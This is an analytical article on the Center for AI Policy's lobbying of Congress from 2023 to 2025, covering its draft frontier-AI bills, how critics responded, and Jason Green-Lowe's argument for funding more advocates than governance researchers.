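# Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy and the case for lobbying Congress on AI safety

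## What the Center for AI Policy did in Washington, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small nonprofit in Washington, DC, that lobbied the US Congress from 2023 to 2025 for binding safety law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the time). Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, became its executive director. The fullest account of CAIP's work, and the source of most of what outsiders know about its performance, is a funding appeal that Green-Lowe published in May 2025, as the group was running out of money.

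CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organisation under US tax law. This meant it could endorse candidates for office and lobby without the limits that apply to charities, but its donors could not deduct their gifts from their taxable income, as donors to a charity can. Lobbying means asking lawmakers or, more often, their staff to act on particular legislation. A member of Congress cannot study every subject that comes to a vote, so each office and committee employs staffers who read proposals, meet the people behind them and advise on what to support. CAIP aimed most of its work at these staffers.

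The group worried most about three dangers. The first was bioweapons, because a terrorist might use AI to design a harmful protein and then order the matching DNA by post to a throwaway address. The second was an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve themselves faster than people can supervise. The third and slowest was gradual disempowerment, in which people hand more and more work and decisions to machines until they no longer control the outcome. Green-Lowe believed most AI models add little to any of these risks, so CAIP asked for legislation that would cover only the most advanced general-purpose systems and the chips that run them.

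### Founding and staff

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced the group to the public on 28 August. Thomas Larsen was chief executive, Green-Lowe legislative director and Jakub Kraus chief operating officer. The group's stated aim was to build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government, in the form of a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and hold emergency powers to shut down frontier development. The first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a fund backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

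CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and shortly afterwards most of the founding volunteers left for other projects. Green-Lowe took over as executive director and kept his legislative job, writing CAIP's own bill and reviewing bills written by others. He also recruited the staff, and he wrote all the grant applications until a development director arrived in October 2024.

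After graduating from Harvard Law School in 2010, Green-Lowe worked at small firms that represented people who had been injured, fired or evicted, and part of his legal career was in product-safety litigation. Later he advised homeless shelters on the federal rules attached to their funding, and he did some data science, building models to predict house prices and election results. He said he learned from the litigation how many loopholes lie between a law and its enforcement, and from the shelters how burdensome red tape can be. He had no formal management experience before CAIP. By his own account, he had been an effective altruist for fifteen years, a member of the movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good.

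Hiring was awkward because few people both worried about AI risk and knew how Congress worked. CAIP recruited from those already worried about AI risk, who were mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and from those who knew Congress, and had the two groups train each other. Its lobbyists included Brian Waldrip, who had been legislative director for the Republican congressman John Mica, and Kate Forscey, who had advised Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, on technology. CAIP averaged about six full-time posts over its life. Its staff reached ten in January 2025, and it had been at full strength for only four months when Green-Lowe published his appeal.

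### Why Congress, and why audits

Green-Lowe chose to lobby Congress because it is powerful and its laws tend to last. A president can act alone, but the next president can reverse those actions, as happened to the executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Congress can overrule a court's decision or a state's law, and it very rarely repeals its own statutes.

Green-Lowe also worried about state regulation because federal politicians can pressure governors over a bill even when Congress does not formally override state law (preemption). Members of Congress from California pressured Governor Gavin Newsom after the state legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. States also have little money compared with the companies they would regulate. By Green-Lowe's figures, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the entire Civil Division of California's Department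 of Justice had $20 million.

He expected even less from voluntary standards, because a single company that refused to sign up could still release an unsafe system, and those that did sign up could change their minds. His example was OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, then broke the promise and, in his view, suffered no financial penalty.

Because Congress rarely repeals its statutes, a badly drafted one will last as long as a good one, a drawback missing from this argument. Green-Lowe freely admitted that Congress is also slow and might do nothing on a subject for years, however skilled the advocates.

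Critics also asked why the United States should bind its own developers while China races ahead. Green-Lowe replied that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that pursues goals of its own, would be a disaster for whichever country built it, so neither side gains by cutting corners on safety. He saw a moderate chance that China understands this and will behave responsibly. He thought it much less likely, and very unlikely overall, that reckless development would somehow yield an AI loyal to its makers and that China was also so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would lose the race. His conclusion depends heavily on this second estimate, and a reader who thinks hurried development would probably turn out well has little reason to accept it.

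CAIP mainly asked Congress to require audits of frontier systems by private auditors, with a small government office able to block a release if an audit fell short. Green-Lowe conceded that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better, if anyone could enact and enforce it. But when CAIP raised a ban or a pause with congressional staff, he wrote, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When it discussed audits, staff invited it to return, to meet more senior people and to comment on draft bills. He therefore favored audits, a more modest measure on which CAIP could make some progress.

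Audits would at least have filled a gap, since no federal law then required developers to test a system for catastrophic risk before releasing it. Congress had spent much of the previous two years on two non-binding AI reports. According to Green-Lowe, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared in them only in two footnotes used to dismiss the subject.

This plan kept the stop button of 2023 as a capacity the government could use later. Green-Lowe argued that if the government decided tomorrow to halt advanced AI research, it would not know who owned the chips or who was leasing the data centres, and it would need months to hire people who could find out. Under CAIP's proposed law, the government would start collecting that information and hiring those people immediately, so that a later Congress or president could order a pause and have it take effect.

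### Waiting for a policy window

By 2025, nobody at CAIP expected Congress to pass such a law in an ordinary year. The plan relied on a policy window, a short period, often after a crisis, when lawmakers are ready to act on a subject they have long ignored. Green-Lowe's examples were the PATRIOT Act, passed in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Dodd-Frank banking law, passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and the welfare payments of the 2020 pandemic. Both laws had seemed out of reach before those crises, and the pandemic payments set records. CAIP wanted staffers to have a finished AI bill ready before the next crisis and to know whom to call about it.

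He believed the movement had already missed one such moment. In the spring of 2023, warnings from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alarmed Congress, but people worried about AI safety had neither a concrete bill nor a network in Washington to promote one. The founders had been more hopeful in August 2023, when they wrote in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* that they wanted to use "the current energy" to pass a law while the opportunity lasted.

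That energy faded in 2024. Politico's report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that included the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called himself "freaked out" by frontier systems. By 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI and unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. He wanted to know exactly which harm a law would prevent before legislating.

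Green-Lowe thought a mass movement, the alternative to a crisis, was years away. It would need many thousands of volunteers, and a volunteer usually takes several months to become committed enough to recruit others. He thought CAIP was more likely to keep roughly the influence it had and use it after a disaster. Such a plan is hard to judge from outside because, without a crisis, well-prepared and badly prepared groups produce the same number of laws. CAIP closed before any crisis tested its preparation.

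CAIP promoted a yearly list of smaller measures alongside its large bill. It recommended the list on its *CAIP work* page to offices that wanted to act on AI that year. The 2024 list covered cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

### Methods

CAIP lobbied mainly through half-hour meetings in person. Green-Lowe wrote that it met about once a quarter with most of the people who handled AI policy in the House and the Senate. At these meetings, CAIP's staff explained the catastrophic risks of AI, answered questions and offered introductions to technical experts or worried constituents. He found that many congressional staffers had never heard that AI might endanger the public on a large scale, or had never heard anyone explain the idea calmly.

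To reach staffers who would not have agreed to such a meeting, CAIP held expert briefings on subjects they already followed, such as AI in music, education or national security. The speakers disagreed with one another, and catastrophic risk was often not the main topic. CAIP also held less formal happy hours for staffers and researchers for the same purpose.

Press work helped CAIP get meetings, because a staffer who had seen it quoted in the news was more likely to accept a request to talk. Early coverage was unfriendly. Borderlon's early 2024 Politico article, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, paired CAIP with the similarly named Center for AI Safety and included critics who saw both as a well-funded smokescreen. These critics argued that talk of apocalypse raised barriers for small AI firms and drew attention away from lost jobs and discrimination. By Green-Lowe's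 own assessment, patient work with journalists had since turned the coverage around, and reporters now treated CAIP and its allies as defenders of the public interest.

On 24 February 2025 CAIP brought teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building to demonstrate AI risks. According to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, staffers tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented where drones were deployed. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. The event also started a volunteer network, which grew to 25 colleges. CAIP hoped to add teachers, firefighters and people in other professions, and to bring hundreds of people to Washington that autumn.

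CAIP's last method was building coalitions with industry, open-source developers, academics and rights holders such as the recording industry's trade association. Congressional offices prefer bills that can pass, so they kept asking CAIP what other groups thought of its proposals, and CAIP lost credibility whenever it had no answer. In late 2024 CAIP organised a letter in which twelve organisations urged congressional leaders to pass a set of bipartisan AI bills before the session ended, as the Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* records.

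### Outputs and outcomes

By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP held 406 congressional meetings and 20 events in just under two years, and 46 pieces in mainstream outlets quoted or featured it. The staff also produced 122 blog posts, 70 weekly newsletters for more than 2,000 followers, 16 podcast episodes, 14 research papers and 13 filings with government agencies.

This is a lot of activity for a team of about six, but the meetings were spread thin. The 406 meetings over some 23 months average about 53 a quarter, and two lobbyists had to cover a Congress of 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. The team could have had quarterly contact with "most" of the people responsible for AI policy only if those people were few, or if the pace of meetings rose sharply once the team was complete.

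The results of this activity are much harder to establish. Green-Lowe's strongest claim is that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. He wrote that the edits did things like widen the powers of a safety office, keep safety officials financially independent, or give new powers to an agency able to use them. He described the offices as senior and influential on AI but would not name them, saying this would breach Washington customs, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts before and after the edits. None of the edited bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025), which was unusually unproductive. That is a fair explanation, but the edits still had no effect in law.

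CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsoring offices quoted its support in their press releases. On 11 September 2024 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote, and the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) praised six of them. Of these, Green-Lowe cared most about H.R. 9194, which he called the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. It would have funded work on standards to help companies that make DNA to order spot a dangerous sequence or a suspicious customer. He reported that CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it, which he found "pretty insane" for an uncontroversial bill against a deadly risk. CAIP acknowledged at the time that the standards would be voluntary.

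H.R. 9194 never got out of committee, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, but Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a successor with a Republican colleague in April 2025. The House passed it on 20 July 2026, after CAIP had closed, with $5 million a year for the National Institute of Standards and Technology from 2027 to 2031, according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). It went to the Senate the next day and was not yet law at the end of that month. Nothing in the House debate connects the bill to CAIP. Its supporters also argued for it on grounds far from CAIP's main cause. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* stressed that it would create no new federal mandates.

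CAIP also endorsed two candidates in the 2024 elections based on their answers to a questionnaire: Caroline Gleich, who was running for the Senate in Utah, and Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. Six weeks after the endorsement, Kean wrote to the heads of the large AI companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe thought the letter echoed CAIP's questionnaire.

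CAIP may have prompted Rep. Tom Kean Jr.'s letters, but the evidence is thin. *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (2024), from Kean's office, traced the letters to particular security failures, including a hacker's entry into OpenAI's systems and the alleged theft of Google's trade secrets for Chinese companies, and did not mention CAIP. Kean's questionnaire answer, which the Center for AI Policy (2024) printed with the endorsement, already called for security audits and encryption standards to protect against Chinese theft, so he might have written the letters even without CAIP.

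The remaining claim concerns the defense authorisation and spending bills, which Congress must pass every year. Several offices invited CAIP to propose AI safety measures for the 2026 versions, and it submitted fifteen. The defense act became law in December 2025, after CAIP had closed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Many of these speed up the military's adoption of AI, and others require the Pentagon to write standards for its own use of AI. No public list of CAIP's fifteen proposals appears to exist, so it is unknown whether any provision in the defense act or the spending bills began as one of them.

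The annual defense bill was at least a promising choice for CAIP. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through it. Jakub Kraus, who had been one of CAIP's founding staff, does not credit the group with any of the new provisions in the article.

Green-Lowe based his case for CAIP's influence more on how staffers treated it than on any single bill. He knew that almost any group can get a meeting with a junior aide, because refusing is more trouble than agreeing. But he wrote that CAIP regularly met legislative directors and committee lawyers, who also called to ask for advice. He inferred that they would call again after a disaster, which is a reasonable guess, though only those staffers could confirm it.

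### Lobbying disclosures

US law requires lobbyists to report their spending every quarter, so CAIP's account can be partly checked against its filings. CAIP registered its first lobbyists in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year, as Borderlon reported. Legis1, a website that tallies the filings, put CAIP's spending at $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025 and $483,720 in total since December 2023.

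A later Legis1 page gives $74,165 for the second quarter of 2025 and a total of $531,720, but adding that quarter to the earlier page's total would make $557,885. The earlier page gave $531,720 as the value of the eight filings that named Forscey, so Legis1 may have mistaken one lobbyist's sum for the organisation's. The underlying reports are also inexact, so the total can only be put at about half a million dollars. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that republishes the reports, notes that the law requires only amounts rounded to the nearest $10,000 and that some organisations include spending that does not belong there.

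Legis1 also stated that CAIP used only its own employees to lobby, but ProPublica's database casts doubt on this. One entry, *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, names an employee, Kraus, and gives the purpose as supporting legislation against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A second entry, *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, lists four people who do not appear among CAIP's staff, including Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to two members of the House, and a former senior aide to the House Rules Committee. That engagement has since ended. The client's name differs slightly from CAIP's registered one, so the client is probably, but not certainly, CAIP. If it is, CAIP hired outside lobbyists for at least two quarters.

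At its early 2025 rate, CAIP's reported lobbying spending was about a fifth of its $133,000 monthly budget. Its total lobbying spending since late 2023 was roughly one fiftieth of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024.

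## The draft bill of 2024 and its 2025 revision

CAIP wrote its own bill as model legislation, a complete draft law that an outside group offers lawmakers to adopt in whole or in part. It announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CAIP had already described the bill as matching one part of a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI, on a page dated 11 March, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). The draft had no sponsor in Congress when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). CAIP published a revision, titled the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025.

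In April 2024, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) went through the draft bill section by section in *RTFB*. He supported most of its aims, criticised many of its details, and quoted the most disputed clauses in full.

### Which systems the 2024 act covered

The 2024 draft bill sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, starting with a compute threshold, a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 FLOPs was initially classed as low-concern and would have faced no restrictions. A system at or above that threshold was medium-concern unless it met the test for a higher tier.

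A system counted as high-concern if it had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if its abilities were at or very near the frontier, where nobody yet fully understood the dangers. The developer of a medium-concern system had to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the act, it became high-concern, and the developer had to stop training and report it.

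The act also named an "extremely high-concern" tier but left a new agency 12 months to define it and 30 months to set rules for deployment. The agency was to consider, among other things, whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned, meaning it would reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. Mowshowitz thought no such system could pass with current techniques. In his reading, the tier was a ban, and CAIP had not settled how capable a system had to be before the ban applied, which was the most important question about it.

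### One model's route to release under the 2024 act

If a company planned to train a general-purpose model with 10^26 FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold, and expected it to outperform every existing system, the model would be high-concern because it would be at the frontier. The company would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. It would apply for them to the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, which the act would create. The president would appoint the agency's head, subject to Senate confirmation.

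The company first describes the specific chips it will use, and the agency scores its plans for checking customers' identities, keeping hackers out and preventing physical theft. To train the model, the company must then state the most advanced capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why those would be safe and give a theory of how they will develop. It also sets a maximum compute budget and a timetable, and describes how it will stop the model from escaping during training.

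Each application goes to three officials picked at random, known in the act as AI judges. They consult private technical evaluators and have 60 days to decide. They can approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, and the agency can require precautions such as outside audits and liability insurance. If they reject it, the company can appeal to a fixed board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

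If, halfway through a permitted training run, the model proves far better at biology than the company forecast, the company must follow the plan it submitted for such surprises, which covers telling the government and, if necessary, halting the run. The company needs a new training permit to add a feature that was not in its application.

After training, the company needs a permit to possess the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system and that a thief could copy and run. The permit depends partly on how well the company protects them from theft. The last application is to deploy the model to a specific set of users. For this, the agency looks for evidence of alignment and a plan to monitor the model and shut it down. It also weighs the danger that the model could copy itself, speed up AI research or help with bioweapons and hacking. If the company filed its four applications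 one after another and each took the full 60 days, it would wait 240 days, though it could perhaps file some together.

Mowshowitz worried that a company would not know beforehand what score was good enough, so it might pay for the whole training run and then fail at the last step. He wanted more fixed requirements and fewer points. He also thought the appeals protected the wrong side, because a company could seek approval repeatedly even though the agency's worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model.

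Under the bill, anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could face 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour carrying six months to a year. Mowshowitz noticed that this gap gave companies a reason not to apply for a permit.

Besides these criminal penalties, the 2024 act made developers strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. It made an exception for honest error and allowed punitive damages. A developer could not argue in its defense that it had released the model as open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far.

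### The 2025 revision

Green-Lowe described the second version as "more Republican-friendly", because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. It also covered far fewer companies. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that the new act would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, along with narrow systems of limited use.

If the imagined company spends more than that, it hires an independent auditor, who must certify that the company's safeguards are adequate to prevent a catastrophe. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can demand further safeguards before it issues a deployment permit. If it is still not satisfied, it can block the release. The office would have special powers to recruit technical staff quickly and pay them closer to market rates, so that it has people who can judge the audits.

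Some developers already hired outside evaluators voluntarily. Green-Lowe argued that these evaluators had little bargaining power, since a company could do without them. Companies often gave them an early version of a model that lacked some of the final version's abilities, and too little time to test it. If a company needed a satisfactory audit before it could sell its product, the auditor could insist on proper access.

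CAIP's announcement mentions only a deployment permit, whereas the 2024 act had four permits. An audit just before release would come too late for one of the dangers CAIP feared most, an intelligence explosion, which could begin while a company was still using the model privately. The 2025 act's security standards for data centres and its emergency powers might help in such a case.

The 2025 act also changed the rules on liability. If a model's developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, they would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could generally recover the full damages from any of them. Green-Lowe wanted to stop large developers from handing responsibility to small partners with no money to pay. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf over major security risks, but private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least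 $1 billion in tangible damage.

He defended liability as a complement to audits, because a company will always know things about its own model that the government does not, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to act on that knowledge. The $1 billion floor weakens this incentive for smaller disasters, since a group that lost $900 million could not use the act's private right to sue, however careless the developer had been.

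The two versions differ most on chips. According to *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the 2024 act would have created a registry of high-performance AI hardware and made it a crime to buy, sell or transport one covered chip without the required form. The 2025 act asked for reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. The government would still see who was accumulating chips in bulk, with much less trouble for everyone else.

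In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy called the revised act ambitious by the standards of Congress but "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for humanity's survival. It invited congressional offices to take any part of it they liked, without insisting on credit.

### The Senate's narrower plan

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a two-page framework of their own in April 2024 and turned it into a bill that December. Their bill dealt with the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. It had no provision for an AI that escapes human control, as Green-Lowe pointed out, or for one that upsets the balance of power between countries. It also put more weight on industry. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, new requirements should not keep out new entrants, and American firms should keep their advantage over foreign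 adversaries.

The Senate plan had four sponsors from the start, while CAIP's bill had none. But oversight designed to catch weapons risks would miss a model that is dangerous when it pursues its own goals, even if it is harmless in a terrorist's hands. CAIP still endorsed the senators' bill, formally titled the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Kraus listed the endorsement in *AI Policy Weekly #77* and described the bill as covering cyber risks as well as weapons.

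### Emergency powers and checks on the agency

The harshest critic of the 2024 act was Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who wrote the article in Reason. He called its emergency powers "dictatorial". By his account, the agency's administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months without asking anyone. If the president declared an emergency, the administrator could also seize and destroy hardware and software, and send guards to remove people from buildings.

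Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. He called Chilson's account deeply misleading, but in the letter he corrected only how long the powers would last and did not dispute the seizures or the guards. With a presidential declaration, the powers could last up to a year before Congress had to extend them.

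Mowshowitz gave a better defence. He thought a president who believed an AI was about to cause a catastrophe would stop it whatever the law allowed, so Congress might as well grant the power openly. Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that without rules agreed in advance, officials might lose days working out what they were allowed to do, or panic and nationalise all advanced AI over a small threat. This is a good case for some emergency powers, but it does not justify the 2024 act's catch-all clause, which let the administrator take any other action consistent with the act that they thought necessary against an imminent major risk. The 2025 version promised specific procedures and compensation for innocent parties.

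Chilson also accused CAIP of trying to put the agency beyond the reach of Congress and the courts, and he was partly right. He wrote that the bill exempted the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rules. The clause he cited only let an urgent rule take effect without the usual waiting period, and Congress could still cancel it. But another clause let the agency bring back a cancelled rule after changing a single important threshold or consequence by 20%. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about this second clause and wanted CAIP to delete it.

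A third clause protected only stricter rules. A court could weaken such a rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. CAIP evidently feared that companies would use lawsuits to gradually weaken the rules. The clause would also protect a strict rule that turned out to be a mistake.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the whole permit system as an unconstitutional "prior restraint", the legal term for requiring permission to speak or publish. Mowshowitz replied that Cato's people object to every such bill in these terms. That may be true, but a court could agree with Duffield, and the 2025 act still required permission to deploy.

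### Open models, small firms and capture

Chilson claimed that the 2024 act would regulate even weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe replied that it explicitly exempted weather models. Mowshowitz found weather forecasting on a list of uses that qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption.

They also disagreed about open-source AI. Chilson wrote that open projects would have to verify the identity of every user. Green-Lowe answered in his letter that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither measure would free a project from having to track its users. Mowshowitz, who favoured strict rules, thought the effect on the most capable open models would be severe. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot trace its users, prevent modifications or shut it down,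 so the model would fail most of the act's tests for deployment. He concluded that the act should simply ban open weights for high-concern systems. CAIP instead left the decision to the agency, telling it to weigh the risks and benefits.

Officials with this much discretion might favour companies they know. The 2024 act let them score an applicant's resources and reputation, and Mowshowitz feared this could shut out newcomers or anyone the administration disliked. The act had some protection against industry capture. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz wondered whether this was too harsh, since it would rule out many people who understood the technology.

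The $1 billion exemption in the 2025 act largely answers the complaint that regulation entrenches big firms, because only big firms would have to comply. But the revision creates a new risk of capture if developers choose and pay their own auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient. The government's review of each audit is a safeguard only if the office has enough good staff. A House bill of July 2026, summarised by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), would go further and have a federal official license and oversee the auditors.

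### Thresholds that go out of date

Mowshowitz thought 10^24 FLOPs was too low a threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, ten times as much, for the general-purpose models it regards as posing systemic risk. A low threshold burdens ordinary developers more each year as computing gets cheaper.

The opposite problem is that a threshold set high enough to spare small developers will miss some dangerous systems. This problem has grown since CAIP wrote its bill. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found that capabilities once limited to frontier systems had spread to models that need little computing power. Compression techniques and agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, explain part of this spread.

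The 2024 act could partly cope with this, because its high-concern tier depended on capabilities and the agency would review the thresholds every year. Mowshowitz noted that the agency would review only whether the thresholds were adequate, and he wanted it to drop unnecessary ones too. The 2025 act copes less well because it exempts developers based on how much they spend. A cheap model could have the same abilities as a covered one and need no audit. The revision gave CAIP a simpler and more acceptable bill, but one that relied more on dangerous models staying expensive to develop.

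### China and developers abroad

Green-Lowe expected his bill to widen America's lead over China. He argued that much Chinese progress came from copying American work, and that the bill's cybersecurity and customer checks would slow that copying more than the audits would slow American companies. But Congress could pass the security rules without the audits and slow the copying just as much. His argument shows that the package as a whole might not help China, but it isn't a reason to include the audits.

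The answer also depends on how long the audits take. Green-Lowe was assuming a three-week delay when he dismissed the danger of losing the race. That assumption might fit the 2025 act, but the 2024 act allowed 60 days for a single application.

Developers might also move to a country with no such law. The 2024 act partly addressed this by scoring companies on their plans to prevent use of a model in places without adequate safety legislation. This would pressure a company based in America but do little about one that had already left and sold its models elsewhere. Only agreements between countries could cover such companies. Green-Lowe supported binding agreements and thought the United States would negotiate them more easily once it regulated its own companies.

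### What the bill would cost

In CAIP's last normal week of work, Claudia Wilson, a policy analyst there who had worked for the Boston Consulting Group and the OECD, finished an estimate of the bill's cost. CAIP put it at about $60 million a year for government and $1 billion for industry. Green-Lowe said the estimate covered both direct and indirect compliance costs, and he wanted it to show that safety rules need not end innovation.

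The government figure looks low compared with what the existing federal centre for AI testing needs. The think tank IFP put that centre's budget at $15 million a year and estimated that it needed at least $84 million to do the work the Trump administration had assigned it, such as developing evaluations and monitoring the field. CAIP's office would also have to review audits and decide whether to block products. However, private auditors would do most of the testing at the developers' expense.

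The largest cost to industry might come from the government blocking a model. Every developer covered by the 2025 act would have spent at least $1 billion on training, so if a company could not fix a blocked model, the loss could be as large as CAIP's cost estimate for the entire industry.

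## The 2025 case for more advocates and fewer researchers

Green-Lowe's funding appeal was the first of seven posts he published in May and June 2025 as *An Activist View of AI Governance*. In the second to fifth posts, he turned from CAIP to the wider AI safety movement and argued that it had too many people doing AI governance research and too few doing advocacy. Governance research is the study of how governments and companies should control AI. Advocacy means arguing for a policy and taking the argument to people who can enact it.

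### Why governance ideas need promotion

Green-Lowe began by arguing that technical safety research is held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, whereas the problem in governance is incentives. AI developers already want systems that reliably do what their users intend, because such systems are better products, so they should need little persuasion to adopt an affordable way to make models safer. But a company that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit and prestige, while everyone shares the danger. Further study of this problem does not make the company behave differently.

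Green-Lowe was probably too generous to the developers. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, cites ratings of AI companies by the group SaferAI. The best company scored 35%, but one that combined every good practice already used somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%. Companies evidently leave known safety measures unused. This weakens the claim that technical ideas spread unaided, but it supports Green-Lowe's larger case, because these companies need a reason to act more than they need new ideas.

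Companies that expect to lose from an AI governance law will fight it in Congress, and their chief executives are often better known and more popular than the committee chairs they oppose. An advocate therefore has to show politicians support from voters, donors or other interest groups as well as evidence that the policy is good.

Congressional staffers have little time for any one AI proposal, even one that nobody opposes. Green-Lowe imagined a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year, or nearly 58 a week, and covers six fields, such as health care, energy and technology. Each field gets 500 hours. If technology contains 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour a year. He cut this to 20 or 30 minutes because the staffer also has to answer meeting requests, follow the news and calm angry constituents. That might be enough for an expert, but the typical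 staffer in his account is a recent political science graduate who has never tried to code.

These numbers are illustrative. In practice, a staffer gives most proposals no attention and a few proposals days of it. This makes personal access more valuable, since an advocate whose bill becomes one of those few gets far more than an hour of the staffer's time. But a larger movement would still be limited by the length of the staffer's working year, so ten times as many advocates would not get ten times as much attention.

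Green-Lowe's own meetings provided his best evidence that advocates still had easy work to do that required no new research. In December 2024, people in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

Segerie concluded that a single half-hour meeting with a busy official achieves almost nothing and that advocates have to keep coming back. He cited a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known forms of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If he is right, the movement needs more advocates, but each of CAIP's 406 meetings also achieved less than it might seem.

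### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted the movement's researchers and advocates using the websites of relevant organisations and some LinkedIn profiles. He classed people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to their organisation's work. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, and people who opposed any coordinated control of AI. By his count, the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

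He excluded CAIP's ten employees from this ratio because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. He also excluded 64 researchers at three organisations he placed in the UK: 32 at GovAI, 20 at Apollo Research and 12 at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He left them out even though much of their work seemed to him to apply to the United States and he knew of no similar group of British advocates lobbying Washington.

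Some researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe thought this did less good than full-time advocacy, because part-time advocates get little practice and have few contacts. He made the generous assumption that all 200 or so researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as professionals. This would add the equivalent of ten full-time advocates and remove the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers.

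| Choice | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's main count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Allowing for researchers who also advocate | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |
| Making both of these changes | about 180 | about 75 | 2.4 |
| Adding the 64 UK researchers to the main count | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

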